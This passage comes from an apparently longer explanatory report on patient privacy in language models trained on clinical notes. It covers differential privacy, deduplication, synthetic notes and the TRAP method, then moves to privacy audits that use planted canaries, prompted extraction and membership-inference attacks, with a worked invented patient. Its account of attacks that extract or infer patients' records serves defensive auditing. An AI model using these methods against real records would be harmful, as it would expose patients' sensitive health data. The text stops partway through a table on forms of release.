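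False claims are also hard to correct. The digital rights group noyb, which helped Holmen complain to regulators, describes an earlier case in *AI hallucinations*. In that case, OpenAI said it could block a public figure's wrong date of birth for certain prompts but could not correct it. Hospital staff cannot find and edit a sentence in a model's weights the way they can amend a chart at a patient's request.

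False statements can also affect treatment. The model wrote that 18 patients with HIV did not have it. If a clinician accepted a draft with this error, a colleague might later prescribe a drug that interacts badly with the patient's HIV medicine.

A model's errors give readers a reason to doubt its output, but this protects patients only if readers know how often the model is wrong and care enough to check. An employer who quietly rejects every applicant flagged for HIV may do neither. With the 3% error rate above, the model would flag 60 people with HIV and 297 without it among 10,000 patients, and the employer would reject any of the 357 who applied. Marsh's brother might doubt the output and still ask her about it, and she would then have to lie or tell him.

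## Privacy protections applied during training

After the notes are prepared, a developer can still protect privacy by changing how the model learns from them. Deleting repeated text takes little effort but does not guarantee privacy. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the trained model, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Removing duplicates

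Deleting repeats is an obvious place to start, but a rule that catches only exact copies leaves the edited versions that clinicians paste forward.

A looser rule might delete any sentence that shares 80% of its words with an earlier one. But "Continue weekly sessions and sertraline 50 mg" and "Continue weekly sessions and sertraline 100 mg" differ by only one word, so the rule could delete the only record that Ellen Marsh's dose doubled. It would also keep both "She has had HIV since 2009" and "HIV positive for 17 years", which reveal the same information, because they share few words. Keeping only the latest version of each line would preserve her current dose but lose the history that a predictive model needs.

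Even perfect deduplication would leave one copy of each line, and a model may be able to memorize a line from a single copy. In the family-practice test by Ronaghi and colleagues, 62.5% of the revealing passages that belonged to a single patient appeared in only one of that patient's notes, yet the model reproduced them after three training passes. Some of these passages may have had edited copies elsewhere that an exact search would miss. Deduplication can therefore lower the average risk, but it can't guarantee any particular patient's privacy.

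### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy compares two training runs, one with a given record in the data and one without it. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness that the developer adds to training. Suppose S is the set of models that complete "Ellen Marsh has had HIV since" with "2009", and that training without Marsh's note has a 1% chance of producing such a model. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so training with her note has at most about a 2.72% chance, plus δ. A smaller ε gives a tighter limit.

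The other number, δ, is an allowance for outcomes that break the ε limit. It has to be very small, because a process that published one randomly chosen note in full would satisfy the definition with ε of 0 and δ of 1/n, where n is the number of notes. Each note would have only a 1/n chance of being the one published. *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, a study of radiology reports by Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026), recommends a δ of 1/n², which is about two in a billion for its 20,883 training reports.

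### How private training works

The standard method, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, is called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). It changes ordinary training at each step:

1. The software picks a random batch of notes and computes a separate gradient for each one. A gradient is the direction and size of the change to the weights that would improve the model's predictions on that note.
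2. It clips any gradient that is too long. If the limit is 1 and a note's gradient has length 5, the software divides it by 5. A gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to the clipping limit, and uses the noisy total to adjust the weights.
4. It records how much privacy the step has used and stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

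Clipping matters most for notes with unusual details, which tend to have large gradients. Training then adds noise to hide what remains of any one note's influence. For example, if 100 notes in a batch each push the weights by 1 in the same direction, and the noise in that direction is typically about 1, the model still learns what the notes share. If only Marsh's note pushes in some direction, the noise is about as large as the push.

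The simplest way to calculate total privacy loss is to add up the loss, ε, from each training step, so 652 steps at 0.01 each would total 6.52. Developers can prove a much smaller total with more precise methods, partly because each random batch leaves out most of the notes. Prompting the trained model adds no privacy loss, however many questions people ask, but training again on the same notes adds more, as does training twenty versions and keeping the best.

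### One note or one patient

The guarantee of differential privacy depends on what counts as a record. In most language-model training, a record is one note or even a fragment of a note. *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models* (Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues, 2026) cites the language model VaultGemma, whose guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. Its developers found no detectable memorisation when they prompted it with 50 tokens from its training documents. But a long discharge summary could fill several 1,024-token sequences, and the guarantee applies to each one separately.

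The family-practice collection has 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients, or about 14 each. Suppose a developer trained on it with an ε of 1 per note. Removing one of Marsh's 14 notes would barely change the model, but the other 13 might all mention her HIV. Removing her completely would mean taking out all 14, and each removal can change the probability of any training result by a factor of up to e. The guarantee for Marsh as a person is therefore only that ε is at most 14.

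The table shows what different values of ε allow, assuming that δ is negligible and that an attacker is trying to work out whether a patient's data were in the training set. The guarantee limits how much the trained model can multiply the attacker's odds.

| ε for the whole patient | Odds can rise by a factor of | If the attacker began at 50% | If the attacker began at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | At most 73% | At most 2.7% |
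| 4 | 55 | At most 98% | At most 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | At most 99.97% | At most 97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | At most 99.995% | At most 99.6% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | At most 99.9999% | At most 99.99% |

An ε of 14 gives almost no guarantee. An attacker might do worse than this bound allows, because it assumes the worst case at every step, and a closer analysis of the training run might prove a smaller ε for each patient. However, 14 is only the average number of notes per patient. For a patient with 60 notes, the same bound is 60, and patients with the longest records often have the most private information to expose.

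The δ allowance grows too. With ε of 1 per note and 14 notes, the general bound multiplies δ by about 700,000. If the developer had set δ at 1/n, or one in 378,035, the allowance for a whole patient would exceed 1 and the guarantee would be meaningless. With δ at 1/n², the patient's allowance would be about 0.000005, which is still acceptable.

Patient-level training combines the gradients from all of a patient's notes, clips the combined gradient once, and adds noise based on the clipping limit. Removing a patient can then change the sum of the patients' gradients by no more than that limit, whether the patient has one note or many, so an ε of 1 gives both the same privacy guarantee.

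This makes learning harder because the model has 26,948 separate contributions to learn from instead of 378,035. A developer could instead keep at most three notes per patient. That would turn an ε of 1 per note into an ε of at most 3 per patient, but it would discard at least 79% of the notes. Even patient-level training would not cover information about Marsh in other people's records. For example, a sentence in her brother's notes about his sister driving the school bus would be part of his contribution.

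### The cost in accuracy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much differentially private training lowers performance on a fairly simple task, labeling radiology reports with findings such as pneumonia or fracture. They fine-tuned three small models, with 11 to 42 million weights, and trained only a small adapter because fewer trainable weights need less noise overall. They tested ε values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and the scores rose as ε increased.

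The table compares models trained with and without differential privacy. The scores are weighted F1, which is the average of each class's F1 weighted by how common the class is. The CT score for the private model comes from an earlier version of the study, in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) described the privacy level as moderate.

| Training method | Chest X-ray reports | CT reports |
|---|---|---|
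| All weights, no differential privacy | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Adapter only, no differential privacy | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Adapter only, with differential privacy | 0.89 | 0.59 |

On the X-ray reports, using an adapter lowered the score much more than the noise did. On the longer and more complex CT reports, the noise lowered it by a further 0.20. A hospital therefore can't assume that a small loss on one kind of report means a small loss on another.

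The 0.89 is also less impressive than it looks. It required an ε of 10, which the paper's abstract describes as moderate but which is weak on the paper's own scale. That ε allows an attacker's odds to rise 22,026-fold. The labels treated as correct came from another program, so the score measures agreement with that program and not with radiologists. Most findings are absent from most reports, which inflates a weighted score. If 10% of the labels were positive, a program that always answered "absent" would score about 0.85.

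The researchers showed that private training reduced copying. Without it, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the reports completed one patient's report with the correct measurements, 24 × 17 mm, and sometimes continued into the next patient's report. In a separate test with a BERT model, lower values of ε made the generated findings less similar to the originals. This supports the theory, but measuring similarity is a weaker test than a deliberate attack, which they left for later work.

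Other studies report a wide range of accuracy losses from differential privacy. *Fed-XLM-R*, which tested a classifier for mental health triage, reports accuracy of 0.806 at an ε of 0.1, 0.883 at 1 and 0.920 at 10, the same as without differential privacy. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) cites earlier clinical work in which accuracy fell by 40% or more. It favours knowledge distillation, in which a privately trained "teacher" model generates artificial examples and labels them with its own probabilities, and a smaller "student" model is trained on those. The student is not trained on the real notes, so it has the same privacy guarantee as the teacher.

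### Private models that still produce identifiers

Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether private training keeps identifiers out of generated notes. They fine-tuned three models for four passes over 1,304 clinical notes from the 2014 de-identification contest. The names and other identifiers in those notes were realistic substitutes, so the experiment exposed no real patients.

For each training note, the researchers extracted key phrases, such as "chest pain" and "atenolol", and removed any identifiers from the list. They then asked the model to write a note using those phrases, and checked whether the result contained identifiers from the original. The table gives the number of notes, out of 1,304, whose identifiers appeared in the result, averaged over three runs with the shorter list of phrases.

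| ε per note | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 30 | 19 | 28 |
| No differential privacy | 29 | 25 | 49 |

Private training clearly reduced leakage from GPT-2, but Llama 3.1 produced identifiers for almost as many notes at an ε of 1 as without privacy protection. Results were also mixed with longer lists of phrases. A rise in leakage with ε was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and list length, although nine runs per combination were too few to detect a modest effect.

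These results do not show that the guarantee failed. A model trained with differential privacy can still write a patient's name or employer, but it would be nearly as likely to do so if any one note had been left out of the training data. In one of the study's examples, the original patient worked at "Alaska Air", the prompt contained "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines". A model trained without that note might well have written the same thing.

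With an ε of 1, the study's δ of 1/1,304 and an average of 27 affected notes, the formula implies that at least nine or ten would have been affected even if the note in question had been left out of the training data. The researchers did not test notes left out of training, so the real number could be anywhere from that minimum to all 27. They think much of the leakage came from identifiers that were already in the models' original training data and that fine-tuning then reinforced.

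The guarantee also covered one note at a time. The collection includes several notes about the same patient over time, so a name could remain in the data after any single note was removed. A δ of 1/n would also allow a process to publish a whole note at random and still meet the guarantee, as in the example above.

The prompts were a larger problem. When the researchers left identifiers in the lists of key phrases, Llama 3.1 reproduced identifiers in 257 to 323 notes, regardless of ε. The differential privacy guarantee covers the model's training but not the prompts, which came directly from the real notes. A hospital that releases synthetic notes made this way can't describe them as differentially private, even if the model was trained with differential privacy.

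Sarkar and colleagues (2026) conclude that the notes would not meet HIPAA's de-identification standard. That is right for Safe Harbor, which requires removing listed identifiers regardless of how they got into the text. A hospital using private training would therefore still need to de-identify the training notes beforehand and filter the model's output.

### Synthetic notes instead of real ones

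Synthetic notes appeal to developers because they don't seem to describe real patients. The privacy protection they offer depends on how closely each one follows a real note.

In *De-identification is not always enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) first showed that de-identification alone leaves a risk that an attacker can tell whether a note was in the training data. They trained a model to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC. They then attacked it using the probabilities it gave for each code, since a model is often more confident about notes it was trained on. The attacker's advantage was 0.47, which is the share of training notes the attack correctly identified minus the share of other notes it wrongly flagged.

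Like the earlier attack on BERT, this one works only for someone who already has the patient's note. The test also gave the attack known examples from the program it targeted, as a deliberate worst case, so an outsider would probably do less well.

The researchers then extracted key phrases from each of 4,033 real notes and had GPT-3.5 write a new note from each list. A program trained on the synthetic notes had an F1 of 0.66 to 0.68, compared with 0.69 for one trained on the real notes. The attacker's advantage fell only from 0.37 to between 0.32 and 0.35. Each synthetic note followed the phrases of a real one in order, so it kept much of what made the original useful and recognisable.

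Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, fine-tuned a model on MIMIC notes with differential privacy (ε = 8). They then generated synthetic notes by prompting the model mainly with diagnosis codes, so no synthetic note was a rewrite of a particular real one. They trained new classifiers on the synthetic notes and tested them on real ones.

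| Training text | F1, three commonest codes | F1, ten commonest codes | F1, ten codes counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Synthetic notes, no differential privacy | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic notes, ε of 8 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Differential privacy reduced performance only slightly for the three most common codes but greatly for the ten most common, especially when each code counted equally, which gives the less common ones more weight. This is because the noise it adds hides patterns shared by few notes more thoroughly than patterns shared by thousands. Synthetic notes made this way would suit testing billing software better than research on a rare disease, where the real notes are also the most identifying.

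In another test, software was trained to work out which words in a note refer to the same person or thing. It scored 0.55 when trained on real notes and 0.44 when trained on synthetic notes, whether ordinary or private. Both kinds of synthetic text were apparently too inconsistent for the software to learn this skill, so noise was not the only problem. Ramesh and colleagues also found some leakage from the private models.

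Synthetic notes are promising for training de-identification software, which needs realistic names and dates in context more than a coherent medical history. However, *Measuring the gap* describes conflicting evidence on whether synthetic notes capture a hospital's own style well enough, and cites several studies in which performance dropped.

### Penalising what only one record explains

DP-SGD limits every note's influence in the same way, whether the model is learning that pneumonia causes a cough or that Marsh has HIV. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tried to target only the second kind of learning. Their method splits the training data in half and trains a reference model on one half. It then trains the target model, the one the developer will release, on the other half, and penalises it for any token that it predicts much more confidently than the reference model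 does:

penalty = w × max(0, log p(target) − log p(reference) − threshold)

Here each p is the probability that a model assigns to the correct token, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Both models will assign "bus" a high probability after "She drives the school", so there is no penalty. If the target model assigns "2009" a probability of 0.6 and the reference model assigns it 0.02, the difference in logarithms is 3.4. With a threshold of 0 and w of 1, the penalty exactly cancels the push to learn "2009" any better. The penalty is calculated from the two models' probabilities, so nobody has to mark which words are sensitive.

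The researchers tested TRAP on student essays containing personal details, on invented job applications, and on published medical cases to which they had attached an invented patient code. After training on the medical cases, they gave the model only the code and checked whether it had memorised the diagnosis. TRAP reduced memorisation to near the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. Differential privacy reached that level only by losing most of the performance gained from fine-tuning.

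Their experiments also support some simpler precautions. Memorisation kept rising after performance on unseen text had peaked, until training had lasted about ten times as long. Stopping at the peak therefore prevented much of the memorisation, and a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller, reduced it further. Larger training sets also helped, but Sarkar and colleagues (2024) found that halving the number of notes used to train their classifier reduced the attacker's advantage from 0.47 to 0.38.

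Stopping training early gave rare cases the least protection. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples contained a random number that the model could only memorise. The other 1,980 were ordinary, and they kept improving performance on unseen text for several passes, each of which gave the model another chance to memorise the 20 numbers. In a hospital's notes, patients with unusual histories would be in the same position. TRAP brought memorisation of the numbers close to the untrained level, but this result is approximate because there were only 20 of them.

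TRAP offers no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. The released model also learns directly from only half the data. With clinical notes, the developer would have to keep all of a patient's notes in the same half. If software assigned notes at random, each half would get about seven of Marsh's 14 notes. Both models could then learn "2009", and the penalty would treat her diagnosis date as common knowledge.

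## Privacy audits before release

A privacy audit is a planned set of attacks that a developer or an outside assessor runs on a model to measure what it reveals. A developer can use one even when it cannot offer a useful mathematical guarantee of privacy.

One successful attack proves that a model can expose patients, but a failed attack proves much less, because the method may have been weak or the sample may have missed the exposed patients. An audit that finds no leaks therefore supports only a limited claim, such as "an attacker with these facts and this access, using these methods, would expose fewer than one patient in 300". *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated attacker at least as much information and power as a realistic one would have, so that such claims cover more real attackers.

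### Planted marker records

An auditor can plant invented records, often called canaries, in the training data and later test whether the model memorized them. The auditor knows what each canary contains and whether the model trained on it, and can inspect the results without reading anyone's real notes.

In Mitchell and colleagues' design, 3,000 markers go into the training data and another 3,000 from the same source stay out. The auditor gives the model the first 50 tokens of each marker and checks whether it produces the next ten. Some endings are easy to guess, so the auditor subtracts the number of successes on the markers that stayed out. If the model completed 90 of the planted markers and 15 of the others, training would account for about 75 of the completions.

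Random strings can be poor markers for models fine-tuned with a small adapter, which may be unable to learn them. Mitchell and colleagues instead use a language model, set to choose less likely words than usual, to write markers in the style of the training data. In tests on emails from the energy company Enron, models fine-tuned with an adapter memorised these markers more readily than markers of earlier designs, which makes the audit more sensitive. An auditor can also plant the same marker eight times to imitate copy-forward, which would increase the patient's risk if done with a real record.

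Stibbe and colleagues planted a simpler marker, a random letter A or B, at the end of the coded records of 228,508 hospital patients, then tested which letter the trained model favoured for each patient. Medical knowledge cannot help predict the letter, so any success must come from memorisation. The AUROC was 0.512 early in training and 0.549 at the point in training when the model performed best on new patients. The latter corresponds to picking the right letter for roughly 53% of patients. For patients outside the training data, the AUROC stayed at chance.

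They also trained a copy of the model on only 1,000 patients for far too long, and that copy recovered almost every letter. This positive control, a case where the test should find something, shows that the weak result for the full model was not due to a broken test. The test could still miss a few badly exposed patients among 228,508.

Stibbe and colleagues put the letters into a separate model that they trained in the same way, so the result is only indirect evidence about the original. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting markers in the model that the developer will release. Even then, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) cautions against reading marker results as privacy guarantees for natural training records.

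### Prompted extraction

For real notes, the auditor prompts the model with facts about a patient, or with the opening of a note, and compares the output with the record. The prompts should match what plausible attackers would know, as in the graded tests by Ronaghi and colleagues. The auditor should also run the same prompts on a model not trained on the notes, as Li and colleagues did with the Yale records.

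A recent audit shows how a perfect score can be misleading. Balachandran (2026), in *Osler*, describes two models that choose among fixed answers, such as billing codes. About a third of their training examples came from MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the public hospital collection. Balachandran gave the smaller model the first 128 tokens of each of 300 discharge notes and found no copied passages, with the longest match to the real text being a single token.

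That is suspiciously low, since even an ordinary language model would sometimes guess two or three words in a row. For example, "Past Medical" is usually followed by "History". The model may write badly because it was trained to choose answers, in which case it would not reproduce a note in this test even if its weights retained one. A positive control, such as a copy of the model deliberately overtrained on a few notes, would help show whether the test can detect memorized notes.

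The larger Osler model has no component for producing text, which is a stronger protection against prompting than any test result. Its weights are public, though, so someone could try to attach such a component. The model can also still reveal whether a particular record was in its training data.

### What membership reveals

How much a successful membership test reveals depends on whose records the developer used. If Harbour General trained a model on all its patients' notes, the attacker learns that Ellen Marsh was once a patient there. If an HIV clinic trained a model only on its own patients' notes, the attacker learns that she has HIV.

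The attacker's copy of the note does not need to mention HIV. Suppose an insurance clerk has a letter about Marsh's pneumonia that leaves out the HIV, and the clinic included the same letter in its training data. A successful membership test would reveal the missing diagnosis. A model trained only on a psychiatric ward's notes would create the same problem for its patients. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a model, trained only on cancer patients' data, that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work.

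Specialised datasets are also often small, which makes membership inference easier, as *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out. Aroua and colleagues compare two studies of this attack. The AUROC was near 0.9 for small fine-tuned models in one study and near 0.5 for large models trained on very broad collections in the other. A reassuring result for a general chatbot is therefore weak evidence that a model fine-tuned on the notes of 2,000 patients at an HIV clinic protects their privacy.

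### How a membership test works

The basic test has five steps:

1. Before training, the auditor splits the patients at random into members, whose notes the developer will use, and non-members, whose notes stay out.
2. After training, the auditor runs every note through the model and records its loss, the average of −log p over the note's tokens. A low loss means that the model found the note easy to predict.
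3. The auditor does the same with a reference model that has not trained on the notes, and subtracts the first loss from the second. This difference is the note's score.
4. The auditor sets a cut-off that only a small share of non-members exceed, such as 0.1%.
5. The share of members above the cut-off is the detection rate at that rate of false alarms.

Suppose Marsh's summary has a loss of 1.2 in the hospital's model and 2.0 in the reference model, which gives a score of 0.8. A routine note about a sprained ankle has losses of 0.7 and 0.8, which gives a score of 0.1. Marsh's summary is therefore more likely to have been in the training data, even though the hospital's model predicts the ankle note better.

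The table compares two invented attacks to show how much an AUROC can hide. The first generally gives members slightly higher scores. The second identifies 2% of members with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest.

| | Weak evidence about everyone | Certainty about a few |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Members caught at 0.1% false alarms | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Members caught if 100,000 patients are in the data | About 300 | About 2,100 |

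The second attack looks harmless by AUROC, but it exposes seven times as many patients as the first, 2,000 of them with certainty. For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for measuring success at very low false-alarm rates. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a common attack that uses only the model's loss identified no members of the training set. Earlier studies had often reported results at rates between 3% and 40%.

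Testing at such low rates takes many non-members. With 1,000 of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% depends on a single note.

Knolle and colleagues found that average measures can severely underestimate the risk to individuals. They attacked models trained on seven kinds of medical data, including 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Larger models exposed more patients, and disproportionately those from under-represented groups, whether defined by disease, race, insurance, sex or type of scan. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) adds that group size explains part of this pattern. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, but patients in small groups are at higher risk whatever the cause.

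### The Llemr test

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' coded hospital records, in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (October 2025). They used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 that the developers had held out. The simulated attacker could see the probability of each token but not the model's weights.

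The attack had an AUROC of 0.539 using the loss alone. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it correctly flagged 146 pairs (1.46% of members) and wrongly flagged 100 non-members. That difference is too large to be chance but is of little use to an attacker. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, the probability that a flagged candidate was a member would rise only from 1% to about 1.5%.

The researchers then had ChatGPT reword the pairs while keeping the medical facts, since a real attacker would rarely have the exact training text. The attack did no worse on the reworded pairs, with an AUROC of 0.540 and a detection rate of 1.59%. Methods that focused on the least predictable tokens never scored above 0.55.

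These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because Nemecek and colleagues did not compare Llemr with a reference model or combine the evidence from all of a patient's pairs, the two steps that made the earlier attack on BERT strong.

A membership test can also overstate leakage. Balachandran tested Osler with 2,000 MIMIC-IV examples from its training data and 2,000 from later admissions. The test had an AUROC of 0.54 even on the original models, before any training on those examples, because later admissions differed in wording and in the mix of cases. Nemecek and colleagues did not test their pairs on a model that had not been trained on them, so some of Llemr's 0.539 could also come from differences between the two sets.

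Balachandran subtracted the 0.54 baseline and found that training had added 0.047 for the larger Osler model and 0.025 for the smaller. Both were below the 0.05 limit chosen in advance, but the 95% confidence interval for the larger model ran from 0.032 to 0.063, so its true figure could be above the limit. The result also depended on which examples were tested. Training had reached only about 15.5% of the available examples, and an unfiltered set of 4,000 gave an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level and would have looked like a perfect pass.

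### What replacing the names did to the test

Mireshghallah and colleagues proposed membership inference as a general measure of a model's privacy risk. If that is right, a model should look much safer by this measure after a hospital replaces the names in the training notes. Vakili and Dalianis (2023) tested this prediction at Stockholm University in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails*.

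The experiment used a BERT model trained on MIMIC notes with invented names. It also used a second copy of the 236,114 sentences that contained names, with each name replaced by a different one. This copy stood in for a hospital's original notes, which the model had never seen. In effect, the attacker has a note about Ellen Marsh, and the model was trained on the same note with the name "Joan Pell".

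| Notes the attacker holds | AUROC | Members caught | Correct share of notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same names as in training | 0.882 | 56.6% | 99.0% |
| Different names | 0.865 | 54.8% | 99.0% |

Changing every name in the training data made almost no difference to the membership test's results, even though the model could not reveal a real name because it had never seen one. Vakili and Dalianis conclude that the test measures memorisation of whole passages, not of the sensitive words inside them.

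The result also suggests that someone who holds Marsh's original note could still confirm that a de-identified version was in the training data. For an HIV clinic, that would be a breach however well the software had removed the names. A hospital therefore needs a membership test for this risk, and an extraction test to check whether replacing names has reduced how much the model reveals about a named patient. The experiment covered only one attack, one small model and the replacement of names, so other tests might detect more of the benefit of de-identification.

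### Six tests for models of coded records

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni et al., NeurIPS 2025) proposes six tests for models that outsiders can only prompt. Tonekaboni and colleagues tried the tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on the coded records in MIMIC-IV.

| Test | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | How closely the model's output follows a patient's real record | The closest matches were short records of routine, mostly normal test results |
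| Sensitivity | Whether it predicts a stigmatised diagnosis missing from the prompt | No patients flagged from age alone, more with longer prompts |
| Probing | Whether the model's internal summary of a patient reveals a diagnosis | Close to chance |
| Membership | Whether the record was in the training data | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Whether a prediction survives a change to the patient's details | Held at similar ages in the two main examples |
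| Subgroups | Whether rare or elderly patients are more exposed | Two worrying cases among rare diagnoses, none over 85 |

The perturbation test is meant to distinguish memorisation from generalisation. In one case, the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had a short emergency visit. The prompt did not mention drinking, but 31% of the model's continuations included alcohol abuse. An auditor can test this prediction by changing only the age. If the model makes the same prediction at 46 and 50, it has probably learned a pattern among people who fall. If it does so only at 48, it may have memorised one person. In a toy model built to memorise, changing the identifying detail cut the sensitive output from 100% of sequences to about 2.4%.

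This test can wrongly pass a model, because changing the age may not affect the result if the model can identify a patient from the other codes in the prompt. It can also raise a false alarm, since the risk of many illnesses changes with age. Comparing patients with similar people outside the training data, as in the family-practice study, avoids both problems but requires the list of training patients.

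For the subgroup test, the researchers prompted the model with a patient's age and a code that appeared only once in the training data. The two worrying cases involved codes for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode. These codes are nearly the same as the sensitive diagnosis, so the model may have needed only general knowledge to produce it. Among patients over 85, about 5% of the dataset, the sensitivity test flagged nobody at any prompt length. This is reassuring, but the test flagged a patient only when more than 30% of continuations named the condition. Even in the whole population, it caught at most 11% of patients with a mental health diagnosis.

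An auditor would have to change these tests for narrative text:

- **Finding rare patients.** A program can count codes that appear once. In notes, a language model would first have to extract unusual events, such as a flood rescue.
- **Removing the answer from the prompt.** Deleting the code for HIV is easy. In Marsh's notes the auditor would also have to remove her HIV drug and the sentence about what her brother does not know.
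- **Changing the identity.** Age is the only demographic detail that EHRMamba2 uses. A note can also identify Marsh by name, village, job and family, and the auditor would have to change them together and consistently.
- **Judging the output.** Two codes either match or they don't, but a note can disclose HIV in many different words. Someone must check the program that decides, and must also look for disclosures about relatives.

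### What a clean result means

If an auditor tests an attack on the records of 1,000 randomly chosen patients and finds no leaks, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of all patients are exposed to that attack. In a training collection of one million patients, that is up to about 3,000 people. The limit comes from the chance that the sample includes no exposed patients. If a share p of all patients is exposed, that chance is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%.

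| Patients tested, no leaks found | Highest share still plausible | Patients in a collection of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates, so the true number could be zero. Lowering the limits requires testing many people, about 259,000 to rule out even ten exposed patients in a million.

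The calculation assumes that the auditor chose patients at random and that the attack would expose every vulnerable patient it was tried on. If the attack exposes only half of them, perhaps because the auditor generated one output and an attacker would generate twenty, the limit doubles to 0.6%. A thousand notes from 70 patients do not count as a thousand patients. Finding no leaks overall is also weak evidence that small groups are safe. If 50 of the 1,000 patients were over 85, nearly 6% of that group could still be exposed even if the audit found no leaks among them.

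The limit also doesn't cover attacks that the auditor did not try, and attacks improve. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a method that checks whether fine-tuning has made the correct token more likely in places where the model still predicts the wrong one. The method caught 14.0% of training records at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for earlier work. If one in a hundred candidate records were in the training data, a flag on the same model would be right about 15% of the time with the older method and about 59% with the new one.

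### What an audit report should state

Two audits can use the same name for very different tests. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) compares the membership tests used for four models that generate synthetic patient records. One team trained a classifier and reported its AUROC. Another labelled the closest half of the records as members and reported accuracy. A third ignored the order of events in each record, and the fourth compared records position by position. A hospital choosing among the four could not tell from the scores which model was safest.

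A useful report would let another team repeat the audit. The table gives invented entries for a model trained on one million patients.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 2.1, with its adapter and output filter |
| Training data | One million patients, identifiers removed, one pass |
| Attacker's knowledge | Name, date of birth and latest appointment |
| Attacker's access | Text prompts only, without probabilities or weights |
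| Attacks tried | Extraction with 20 outputs per patient, and membership inference with a reference model |
| Attacks not tried | Further training of the model to make it reveal more |
| Sample | 1,000 patients chosen at random, and 3,000 with sensitive diagnoses |
| Comparisons | Similar patients outside the data, the model before training on notes, and an overtrained positive control |
| Main results | No leaks in the random sample, so up to 0.3% exposed |
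| Low false-alarm result | 0.2% of members caught at a rate of 0.1% |
| Subgroup results | No leaks among 50 patients over 85, so up to 6% exposed |
| Formal guarantee | None |
| Pass mark | Fixed before testing |
| Assessor and date | Outside team, November 2026 |

The version matters because audit results can become outdated. If the developer trains on another year of notes, or publishes the weights after testing only text prompts, the audit no longer covers the model that people can attack. Aroua and colleagues recommend that developers who used differential privacy report the formal guarantee alongside the attack results. Knolle and colleagues want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before release, according to TUM (2026), the Munich university where Knolle works.

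Common tools would make reports easier to compare. CNIL's *PANAME*, a project description from the French data protection authority, notes that no unified framework exists for writing such tests. CNIL and its partners, including the French cybersecurity agency, have been building a shared software library since June 2025 and plan to publish all or part of it. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invites organisations to try the library.

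### Does publishing an audit help attackers?

Developers could reasonably object that some details in a published audit would help attackers. Attackers could reuse a list of prompts that exposed patient information, and a finding that a model leaks mostly about patients with more than 50 notes would help them choose targets. If the developer has already released the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

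The developer can give those details privately to the hospital, an outside assessor or a regulator, and publish the rest. The sample size, the assumptions about the attacker and the overall rates are of little use to an attacker. Researchers have published the attack methods, and Tonekaboni and colleagues released the code for their tests, so an attacker with a downloaded model can use both without the developer's report.

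A hospital that buys the model does not have the training records, so neither the hospital nor the patients can run a proper extraction or membership test. Without a published audit, they would have to rely on the developer's word. If the overall rates alone would put patients in danger, the developer should not release the model.

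## Release decisions, deployment controls and the law

A developer need not destroy a model because an audit finds some leakage. A weakness that would endanger patients if the model were on a public website may matter much less when a few hundred clinicians use it and the hospital can see what they ask. The developer therefore has to decide who gets access, and in what form.

### Four forms of release

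| Form of release | What an attacker can still do | What the developer can do about a leak |
|---|---|---|
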